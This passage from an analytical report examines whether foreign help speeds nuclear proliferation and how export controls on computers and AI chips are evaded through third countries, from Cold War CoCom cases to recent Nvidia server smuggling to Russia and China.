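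He repeated the analysis with only the 18 states that had weapons programmes. He also tried a matched sample, in which he compared recipients with the most similar states that had received no help. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| States compared | Yearly observations | Estimated multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156 states | 5,901 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
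| 18 states with weapons programmes | 398 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| 48 states in the matched sample | 280 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

Help makes success more likely in every estimate, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. For states that already had weapons programmes, the data are compatible with anything from help making almost no difference to help making success 17 times as likely.

Of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in those years, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Leaving out any one of these three did not change Kroenig's findings, but leaving out any two made the effect of assistance statistically insignificant. Kroenig did not find this surprising, since only one successful recipient then remained. North Korea became the fourth recipient to succeed when it tested a weapon in 2006, but the other eight recipients on his list have never built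 a bomb.

The yes-or-no measure also treats very different kinds of help as equal. Brazil counts as a recipient of West German reprocessing technology, although it never built the plant. Kroenig attributes Egypt's failure to a lack of substantial help, yet his list includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980. Britain does not count as a recipient, despite its part in the Manhattan Project. The measure also excludes reactors, so it would miss North Korea's help to Syria even if the data ran past 2000.

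Domestic industry had a larger estimated effect than foreign help. A state that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as a similar state below that level. Foreign help may therefore be most useful to states that already have factories and engineers, but Kroenig's model did not test this.

### Civil cooperation and UN technical aid

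Fuhrmann thinks that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor can contribute to proliferation. Such help creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of experts, which can make leaders more willing to start a weapons programme, and the experts can make the programme more likely to succeed. He found support for both effects in new data on civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, using hazard models for the start of weapons programmes and an analysis of which states acquired the bomb.

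Kroenig, by contrast, found that states that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the result was significant only in some versions of his model. He suggested that some states had accepted the bargain in the NPT, giving up the bomb in return for civil technology. The two studies measured different things, since a state can have many cooperation agreements without receiving a reactor. Even so, because they disagree, the evidence that civil help leads to proliferation is weaker than the evidence that help with enrichment and reprocessing plants does.

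In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller offers a reason for the mixed results. A nuclear energy programme gives a state more technical ability, but it also attracts foreign attention and makes the state more vulnerable to sanctions. A country that relies on imported fuel and reactor parts could lose them if its suppliers discover a weapons programme.

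States also get nuclear help from the IAEA, which provides members with training, equipment and advice for peaceful uses such as medicine, farming and electricity. A study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), examined the years since 1972 and found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to begin pursuing nuclear weapons. Part of this result may reflect which governments ask for fuel-cycle aid. The study covered decisions to start a programme, so it does not show that the aid helped anyone finish a bomb. The aid is also modest compared with the plants that France and the Soviet Union supplied.

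### The selection problem

A government that has decided to build a bomb will look for help, and it may ask for a civil reactor because it wants a weapon. Its determination makes both the help and the bomb more likely, so a simple comparison between recipients and other states will wrongly credit the help with the effects of that determination. This is a serious concern because, in Fuhrmann's own results, states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced such weapons were less likely to.

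Suppliers also choose whom to help, and a sponsor that wants to weaken a rival will prefer a client that is likely to succeed. China had a strong reason to help Pakistan because Pakistan was already determined to match India. Pakistan's success might owe as much to the qualities that attracted China as to what China supplied.

Matching can deal with this only if the researcher can measure the important differences. Kroenig matched states on wealth, rivalries, alliances and other published data, but he had no measure of how much their leaders wanted a bomb or how well they managed large projects. Comparing only states with weapons programmes is a better test, because all of them wanted the bomb to some degree. When Kroenig did this, the estimated increase fell by about half, which suggests that the recipients' ambitions explain some of the original estimate.

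Selection can also make help look less useful than it is. A state with few engineers has more reason to buy a complete plant than a state that can build its own. If the weakest programmes seek the most help, recipients may do badly on average even when the help improves their chances. It is hard to tell from statistical studies of a dozen recipients which of these biases is stronger.

### The case that help matters little

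The strongest sceptics study how weapons programmes work rather than counting transfers. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), Alexander Montgomery argued that states which receive designs and equipment will still struggle without tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and pass on mainly in person. In *Stop Helping Me* (2013), he went further and argued that nuclear assistance can impede a programme. A recipient may organise its work around equipment it does not understand, or depend on a supplier that later withdraws its help, as the Soviet Union did when it recalled its specialists from China in 1960.

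In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues instead that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could deny it. He draws on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and on declassified American government research. A plant using such centrifuges would also be very hard to detect. If he is right, controls on supply cannot prevent proliferation for long, and governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

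Iran and Brazil illustrate his point. Iran did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, 19 years after it bought its first centrifuge designs. Brazil's navy, which developed its own centrifuges, needed about eight years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Iran was at war until 1988 and suspended its enrichment work under diplomatic pressure between 2003 and 2005. Brazil also had more industry and some specialists trained in Germany. Even so, buying the designs did not enable Iran to build a working plant quickly.

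In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans argues that the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is management. He points out that successful weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about seventeen. At least half of the later projects failed, even though nuclear knowledge and equipment had become easier to obtain. Many of the later projects were in developing countries whose rulers interfered with scientists' work, rewarded loyalty over competence and set unrealistic deadlines. This left scientists less free to admit and correct mistakes. Hymans examines Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina in detail, and credits China's success partly to leaders who gave its nuclear scientists more professional freedom.

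Kroenig and Hymans explain Iraq's failure differently. Kroenig emphasises that Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and spent billions of dollars without the help it needed. Hymans blames Saddam Hussein's management. The Iraqi case doesn't show which of them is right, because the programme both lacked help and was badly managed, and bombing and inspections after the Gulf War of 1991 ended it before it was clear whether it would succeed.

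Libya is a better test of whether help can make up for a weak organisation. Despite everything it bought from the Khan network, it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares Iraq and Libya and attributes much of the difference in their progress to state capacity. Libya lacked the institutions and trained people to turn its purchases into a functioning programme.

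### When help saves time

The sceptics show that help is often insufficient, but not that it is useless. Kemp's argument is about basic centrifuges, so it does not apply to the reprocessing plant that France sold Israel. Good management makes a state better able to use what others can teach it, but the state must still learn difficult techniques.

Help is most likely to save time when a capable recipient gets experienced people along with the equipment. Kroenig reports that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant there was fully working. Pakistan could therefore ask them about problems the drawings did not explain. Soviet advisers helped train specialists in China, who kept their skills after the advisers left. A proven weapon design can also save work by reducing the number of options engineers have to develop and test. But it does little for a state that cannot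 produce the nuclear material, as Libya could not.

The time saved by outside help is hard to measure. China tested its first bomb almost ten years after deciding, in January 1955, to build one. Israel took about as long to get from its 1957 agreement with France to its first devices. Both were slower than Hymans's seven-year average for early projects, but that average includes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had much larger scientific and industrial bases. A fair comparison would be with how long China and Israel would have taken on their own. The help plausibly saved each country several years, but the evidence cannot support a precise figure.

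Even a few years can be decisive if other states are trying to stop the programme. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the work at Dimona had advanced, it had few ways left to prevent one.

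## Computers and chips through third countries before the AI controls

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc to keep its weapons industry some years behind their own. From 1949 to 1994 they coordinated the restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. Its members were the United States, most other NATO countries and Japan. They agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods, and each government wrote them into its own law. CoCom was not based on a treaty. It decided by consensus, so any member could block another's request for an exception. According to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, on the Czech history site iBadatelna, the embargo applied to countries with a ruling communist party and a state-owned economy.

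### Why neutral countries were the weak point

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom because they were neutral. Their companies could buy American computers and also traded with the Soviet bloc. The United States claimed that its re-export rules applied to the computers wherever they went, but the police in Vienna or Stockholm had no duty to enforce American law. In the summer of 1986, two shipments took about $11 million worth of specialised computers and related equipment through Austria to East Germany. American officials thought the goods had probably gone on to the Soviet Union but conceded that the shipments had broken no law (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986).

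Banned equipment also reached the Soviet Union from companies in CoCom member countries. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg sold it equipment for shaping quieter submarine propellers after misleading licensing officials. Both governments could prosecute once the sales became public, whereas Austria had no such case to bring in 1986.

### The VAX computers

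In November 1983 American officials learned that a Swedish container ship, the *Elgaren*, was carrying computers bound for the Soviet Union and would stop in Hamburg for seven hours. They told West Germany the day before it arrived. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* recounts that a judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, and that three appeal judges overruled him as the ship's departure approached. Customs officers then unloaded containers holding parts of a VAX, a powerful computer made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

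DEC had sold the equipment, under a US government licence, to a South African company owned by Richard Müller, a West German businessman. Müller's company then sent it towards Sweden, where more of the equipment had already arrived. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that Swedish police and customs officers were watching four crates in the port of Helsingborg, and that South Africa and the United States were each investigating. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, the authorities stopped the equipment an hour before it was due to leave. Sweden then had to work out whether it could return the computer to the United States.

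The licence had covered only the first sale, and nobody in South Africa was checking that the computer stayed there. The seizure depended on an intelligence tip and on the ship's stop in a NATO country, much as the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts did twenty years later. The US Defense Department traded the seized VAXes for an old IBM computer, which it used to track export licences.

### What the Soviet bloc gained, and how far behind it stayed

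The VAX was part of a much larger effort. American intelligence identified more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and 400,000 documents that Soviet agents had acquired in the five years to 1982, most of them American in origin. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that these acquisitions helped several hundred Soviet weapons programmes. Its article *Moscow's Technology Parasites* quotes the CIA director, William Casey, warning of "sophisticated international diversion operations", which the magazine describes as networks of front organisations that moved goods from apparently legitimate foreign buyers to the Soviet Union. American officials wanted tighter controls, so they had reason to stress the losses, but the trade was clearly large.

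The Soviet bloc kept trying to buy Western technology after controls tightened. In December 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, called for more resources to buy technology because CoCom had become stricter. The CIA responded by feeding Soviet buyers faulty designs for microchips and gas turbines, according to Chronik der Mauer, a German history site. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that American customs officers had arrested a man in Miami that year for allegedly trying to ship a $1.1 million VAX computer to Bulgaria.

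In East Germany, the government itself ran the purchasing. Its covert trade agency, Kommerzielle Koordinierung (KoKo), existed to earn Western currency and was led by Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, an officer of the Stasi, the secret police. The historian Blusiewicz writes that KoKo was created by the Stasi and had few limits on what it could do. Traders who worked for the Stasi bought embargoed electronics through Western intermediaries, and one of them obtained chip designs from Toshiba. The Soviet Union also benefited. The Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Enters Computer Age Despite Handicaps* reported in 1985 that East Germany was sending computer components to Moscow to pay for oil and raw materials.

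The bloc mostly used what it bought to make copies. After the late 1960s the Soviet Union promoted American standards among its allies, and IBM's designs became the model for East German computers, according to Inventing Europe. Copying guaranteed a delay. DEC introduced its first VAX in 1977, and the East German manufacturer Robotron brought out a copy only in the late 1980s. East Germany presented its first one-megabit memory chip in September 1988, two years after Toshiba had started mass production, and never made the chip in large numbers. Its planners calculated that even the previous generation of chip cost more than 500 marks to make, while the world price was about five West German marks.

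East Germany had stolen or bought good designs, but it lacked the production equipment and experience to make chips cheaply. CoCom was partly responsible because it also restricted the equipment. The planned economy was probably at least as important, since it gave factories little reason to improve yields, but nobody can fully separate the two causes. Cost mattered less for a missile or a radar, and a few hundred smuggled chips could be enough. CoCom therefore did more to hold back the Soviet bloc's computer industry than to keep Western parts out of its weapons.

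### A bargain for the neutral countries

In 1985 the US Congress allowed the government to treat a country outside CoCom almost like a member if the country adopted comparable export controls. Under this provision, section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, the country had to control its own sensitive exports and stop unauthorised re-exports of American goods. In return, its companies would need fewer American licences.

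Import certificates were an important part of such controls. Before a seller shipped a listed item, the buyer's government certified that the item would enter the country and would not leave again without permission. The seller's government could later ask for proof of delivery. Under this system, a false statement to an Austrian ministry was an offence in Austria, so American officials no longer had to persuade Austrian police to act on violations of American law.

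The neutral countries had good reason to accept. Their industries needed American components, which were worth much more to them than passing computers east. Each could also say it was enforcing its own laws and had not joined a Western bloc. By the early 1990s the United States counted Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland as cooperating countries, along with Ireland, New Zealand and Hong Kong. It is hard to say how much smuggling this prevented, because the Soviet bloc collapsed before the arrangement had run for long.

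### Supercomputers and India's Cray

The United States took a different approach to supercomputers, the fastest machines of the time. Few companies made them, and a buyer could not easily hide one or run it without the maker's help. The government could therefore approve a sale and set conditions on the machine's use. These typically barred work on nuclear weapons and missiles and excluded users from communist countries. Staff at the site logged who ran which programs and for how long, and American officials could inspect the logs.

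India wanted at least two supercomputers from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon. The same machines could help design nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had close ties with the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had reached a tentative deal on safeguards for one $15 million machine, after a year of deadlock.

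India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24, but the United States offered only the single-processor XMP-14. India accepted the smaller machine in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Minister K. Natwar Singh told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the two models used identical processors and that the XMP-14 met India's needs. The underlying technology was the same in both, so the United States was limiting how much computing power India got.

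The Cray went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram wrote in *Fray over Cray* that it remained under direct American security until 1994. Indian newspapers complained that aeronautical engineers could not get access to it, and Cray's officials cited those complaints as evidence that the safeguards worked. There is no public evidence that India used the machine for weapons.

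The restrictions also encouraged India to build its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) after American export rules had obstructed its attempt to buy one, according to Computerworld. C-DAC's first machine, the PARAM 8000 of 1991, could perform a billion calculations a second. It linked many cheaper processors that were on open sale, so C-DAC did not need to match Cray's specialised ones. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reported that the project took 370 million rupees and 300 person-years of work, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 of its machines, four of them abroad. An early export went to a research institute in Moscow.

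The dispute with the United States gave PARAM money and political support, which partly justifies how Indian accounts often present it, as a triumph over American denial. But India would probably have pursued parallel computing anyway, since an Indian aerospace laboratory had already built a small parallel computer in 1986. American computers also remained faster. India Environment Portal's *Giga hit or mega flop?* noted that they could outpace a later model, the PARAM 10000, by ten times. The United States had meanwhile relaxed its restrictions, and Cray was back in India competing with local manufacturers.

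The Cray conditions controlled one machine well, but they could not stop India from getting similar computing power by other means once ordinary processors were good enough.

### Russia's chip imports after 2022

CoCom closed in March 1994. Russia was a founding member of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which lets each government decide its own exports. So when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several partners had to form a new coalition. They drew up a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia's weapons makers need most, from integrated circuits to machine tools.

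Direct sales from the coalition almost stopped. In 2021 the Netherlands had been Russia's main source of integrated circuits, selling it about $20 million worth a month. Sales jumped to $63 million that December, probably because Russia was stockpiling. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that Hong Kong then became the largest source. Hong Kong is a centre for re-exporting electronics, so many of the chips it sends to Russia are probably Western. It had been one of the cooperating countries in CoCom's last years, and it kept a separate status under American export rules after its return to China in 1997, until the United States withdrew that status in 2020.

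Russia has not published detailed customs data since the invasion, so researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics at first relied on other countries' reported exports to Russia. They concluded that Russia's imports of listed goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. In October 2026 they compared those reports with records of individual import transactions. The results, in *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), were much less encouraging.

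| Listed goods | From countries' reported exports | With transaction records |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's imports in 2023 | Below the pre-war level | Possibly at or above the pre-war level |
| China's share of imports | More than 75 per cent | About 50 to 70 per cent |
| Hong Kong's exports since the invasion | Fell by more than half | May have roughly doubled |

The missing trade could be worth $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China. Almost all of China's missing trade is in microelectronics, which the coalition had made its highest priority. Microelectronics is also the only category in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels. The transaction records are less complete after 2023, so the fall they show in 2024 is less certain than the recovery before it.

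### Turkey, the Gulf, the Caucasus and Central Asia

Smaller routes are harder to measure. The United Arab Emirates supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's listed goods in 2023, according to an earlier estimate from the same institute, but the country publishes no product-level trade data. Turkey, the Emirates and Hong Kong import so many Western electronics for their own use or lawful resale that the share going to Russia does not stand out in the statistics.

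Rerouted trade stands out more in small economies. In 2022 Armenia imported about six times as many American chips and processors as in 2021, and sent nearly all of them to Russia. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods that enter one of them can usually continue to Russia without another customs check. EU exports of dual-use goods to Kyrgyzstan rose by about 800 per cent after 2022, and Kyrgyz re-exports of such goods to Russia rose by about 1,200 per cent, according to EU figures reported by Particle.news.

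These increases are large because the trade was tiny before the war. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found little sign that the coalition's former exports to Russia had moved to the customs union on a large scale, though network equipment was a partial exception. Central Asia can still matter for particular goods. Kazakhstan, along with Malaysia and Thailand, helped Russia replace Western bearings and optical parts without relying heavily on China.

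In April 2026 the EU banned some exports to Kyrgyzstan, the first time it had used a power created in 2023 to act against a whole transit country. The ban covers radios and computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says the reason was the risk of re-export to Russia. Kharon, a sanctions research firm, quotes the EU's complaint of a "systematic and persistent failure" to stop the flow. The ban also affects honest Kyrgyz buyers. In China, Turkey and the Emirates, the EU has restricted individual companies, which are easier to replace than a country. Kyrgyzstan had few ways to retaliate.

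### Mark-ups and threats to banks

Even when controls fail to stop a shipment, they can make it more expensive. Between 2021 and 2024, the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87 per cent for Russian buyers and 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025). Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 per cent fewer. Turkish sellers charged Russia an extra 25 to 55 per cent for sanctioned goods, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

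Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300 per cent, or four times what China's other customers paid. Their figure is higher partly because Russia already paid more than others in 2021. Some of the difference may come from Russia buying better or different products within the same customs category. They found a much smaller premium, mostly below 50 per cent, when they compared the prices Russia paid all its suppliers with world prices. Prices did rise, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the method.

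The United States has had more visible success by threatening banks. An executive order of December 2023 allowed it to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. India's sales to Russia of one group of listed goods, mainly electronic components, had been $1–10 million a month in 2023 and reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association. Sales peaked at $137 million in August and dropped to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues see this as a sign of the threat's power, and say that similar warnings changed behaviour in Central Asia.

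Indian banks had much more to lose in the United States than in Russia, where their business was new. China is a harder case. The premium that China charges Russia did not jump after the order, so any added payment risk for Chinese sellers did not show up in prices straight away. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, calculate that China supplied about 58 per cent of Russia's imports in the first four months of 2026. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that China's exports to Russia were worth $61 billion in the first half of the year, more than 20 per cent up on a year earlier. These totals cover all goods, including cars and clothes, but they show that the threat to banks has not isolated Russia from its main supplier.

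In October 2026 the EU made its largest addition to the Russian sanctions list, and more than half of the new names have ties to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commission proposed banning transactions with about 60 more Russian banks and acting against third countries that help Russia evade sanctions. Two days later the EU restricted trade with another 15 organisations linked to Russia's arms industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). All 15 are Russian, so the measure depends on exporters and transit countries recognising the real customer.

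Deryugina and Shepotylo propose that the EU bargain directly with China, giving it better access to European markets in stages if it verifiably ends military-relevant support for Russia and penalising it if it does not. The EU bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, while Russia accounted for 3.6 per cent of China's goods trade. The proposal resembles the bargain that won the cooperation of Austria and Sweden in the 1980s, but those countries had no stake in the Soviet Union's military strength. China may not want Russia to lose the war, and it can retaliate by restricting the minerals that European industry needs.

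### Western processors in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators take apart the Russian drones and missiles they recover and list the foreign parts in a public database. By November 2026 it contained 6,377 component records from 214 weapons and pieces of equipment, according to Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. Ukraine has also found Japanese-made electronics in about 90 per cent of the cruise missiles and drones Russia used in attacks. Most were civilian parts that had come through third countries, according to Chuang (2026), in *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia*.

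Such finds prove that a part reached Russia, but usually not when or by which route. Some chips may have been in Russian warehouses before the invasion. The database also records types of parts rather than how many of each Russia has, so a growing total may only mean that investigators have examined more wreckage.

The Nvidia modules are better evidence because they are recent. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. Its Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI programs inside a robot or drone, reached the market at about that time or later, depending on the version. The Orin modules in Russian weapons therefore almost certainly came through intermediaries after the controls began. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (August 2026) reported one in a new cruise missile and said this might mean the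 missile uses AI.

Ukrainian experts found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in drones that Russia had launched at Zaporizhzhia, apparently to test a system that selects targets by itself. Ukrainian air defence officials said a drone with such a system killed three people there on 6 July. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that Nvidia described the module as an inexpensive model for civilian robots and machine vision.

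Customs records show how scattered the suppliers are. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies, most of them on American and EU sanctions lists, had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, more than 300 companies supplied them, including firms in the Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most made only one sale. Blacklisting such companies after the sale therefore achieves little. Two of the intermediaries were Finnish, and Finland has charged the head of one with violating sanctions. He could face trial because he was in an EU country, but most of the other sellers were outside the coalition's reach.

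Some Chinese resellers also offer Russia complete Nvidia AI servers, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. But a drone needs only one small module, which costs a few hundred dollars and has thousands of civilian buyers.

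## AI chips shipped through third countries

Training a large AI model takes thousands of powerful processors working together, so a company that cannot buy them lawfully needs whole servers. The American controls on sales to China, as revised in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), cover both the chips and the computers that contain them. Their main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The newer H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A sale to China needs a licence, which officials used to refuse by default. Since January 2026, under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, they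 have considered sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory, and weaker chips case by case. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could usually buy any of these chips without a licence, as long as neither it nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. That first sale was lawful, but re-exporting the servers to China without a licence was an offence.

### Resale through intermediary companies

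Nvidia sells many of its chips to firms such as Dell and Super Micro, which build them into servers. Those firms sell the servers to data centre operators, directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). A smuggler therefore needs a company that looks like a genuine customer. In a Florida case, US prosecutors said that Janford Realtor, a firm that had never dealt in property, was a front for sending 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

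In the largest case, prosecutors have charged several employees of the American company Super Micro, including a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over $2.5 billion worth of servers that the company sold to a firm in Southeast Asia. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes the indictment as saying that this firm could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment gives a value only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. The defendants allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

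In December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the case (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and for customers in China, some with military ties. Prosecutors say one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radars. Liaw is awaiting trial, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, a military supplier helped to run the scheme, but that would not prove that the Chinese government directed it. American officials had noticed at least some of the trade, since BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian firm long before the charges became public.

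Singapore is prosecuting a separate group of companies. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to firms in Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that the authorities seized assets worth S$56 million. By mid-November 2026, Singapore had charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, held senior posts at two firms that bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The police say Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud.

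Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the case was not directly tied to American export controls. Like Austria with its import certificates, Singapore can punish a false statement under its own law. The Singaporean inquiry began with an anonymous tip, so the government had apparently missed the trade until then. But it has since brought dozens of charges, which it would have little reason to do if it tolerated the trade.

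American lawmakers singled out Singapore in January 2025 over shipments to China. Singapore's government replied that hardware physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Companies often pay through Singapore for servers that go elsewhere, so Nvidia's large sales there are weak evidence of smuggling.

### Chips made for a hidden customer

A company can also get banned chips by having someone else order them from a factory. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, designs its own AI processors, but since 2020 American rules have barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making them without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made part in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo said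 it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials believed TSMC had made more than two million of these parts and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million. Both figures are estimates of production, and some of the parts may have been faulty. The later Ascend 910C combines two such parts, so two million working parts would be enough for about a million processors.

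On this route, which involved no false customs labels, TSMC could see the design it was manufacturing but had to rely on Sophgo's word about who would use the chips. BIS had already recognised the risk of a hidden customer. In October 2023 it listed 13 Chinese chip companies and required foundries, the factories that make chips for others, to get a licence before supplying them or anyone acting for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. But a foundry could comply only if it knew that a customer was acting for a listed company.

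In January 2025 the United States began requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer is restricted unless a trusted company confirms otherwise. At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) placed 14 Chinese and two Singaporean companies, including Sophgo, on the US trade blacklist. The listing is an administrative decision, not a court verdict. Taiwan's government seems to have missed the transfer, and in June 2025 it added Huawei to its own export control list.

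### Comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Investigators in most of these cases depended on a tip, an informer or a chip they could take apart. They can look for smuggling without any of these by comparing trade statistics. Malaysia's recorded exports to China should roughly match China's recorded imports from Malaysia, and a large gap suggests that somebody has misdescribed the goods.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of their server trade. In 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

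Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction because only the exporter needs to lie. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the importer can declare them accurately to Chinese customs, while the exporter in Malaysia has good reason to misdescribe them. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipping papers described as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, that had been declared as electrical components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Both shipments were bound for another destination in Asia. If they had got through, Malaysia's statistics would have counted them under the wrong heading.

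Some of the gap between Malaysia's recorded exports and China's recorded imports could have other causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a small mark-up. Even a 10 per cent mark-up would add only $60 million to Malaysia's $0.6 billion in exports. Shipments that left Malaysia in December and reached China in January would also make little difference over two years.

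Indirect trade is a more serious possibility. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Malaysia records exports by where it believes they are going. Malaysia has factories that assemble servers. If one of them sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who resells it to China, China will count an import from Malaysia but Malaysia will count an export to Singapore, even if nobody lied. The two customs services may also classify the same goods differently, one as servers and the other as computer parts.

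The prices and contents of the shipments add further doubt. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If exporters declared the original price and importers declared the price they paid, the gap in dollars would exaggerate the number of missing servers. The customs category also includes servers without restricted chips, and for part of the period Nvidia could lawfully sell China a weaker chip, the H20.

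Juniewicz therefore says only that the data are consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. This is reasonable because freight costs and timing differences are much too small to explain the gap, and the seizures show exporters mislabelling goods in this way. But the totals cannot show how much of the gap was lawful trade through Singapore or Hong Kong. They also miss chips that travelled through other countries or that both the exporter and the Chinese importer mislabelled.

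Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*.

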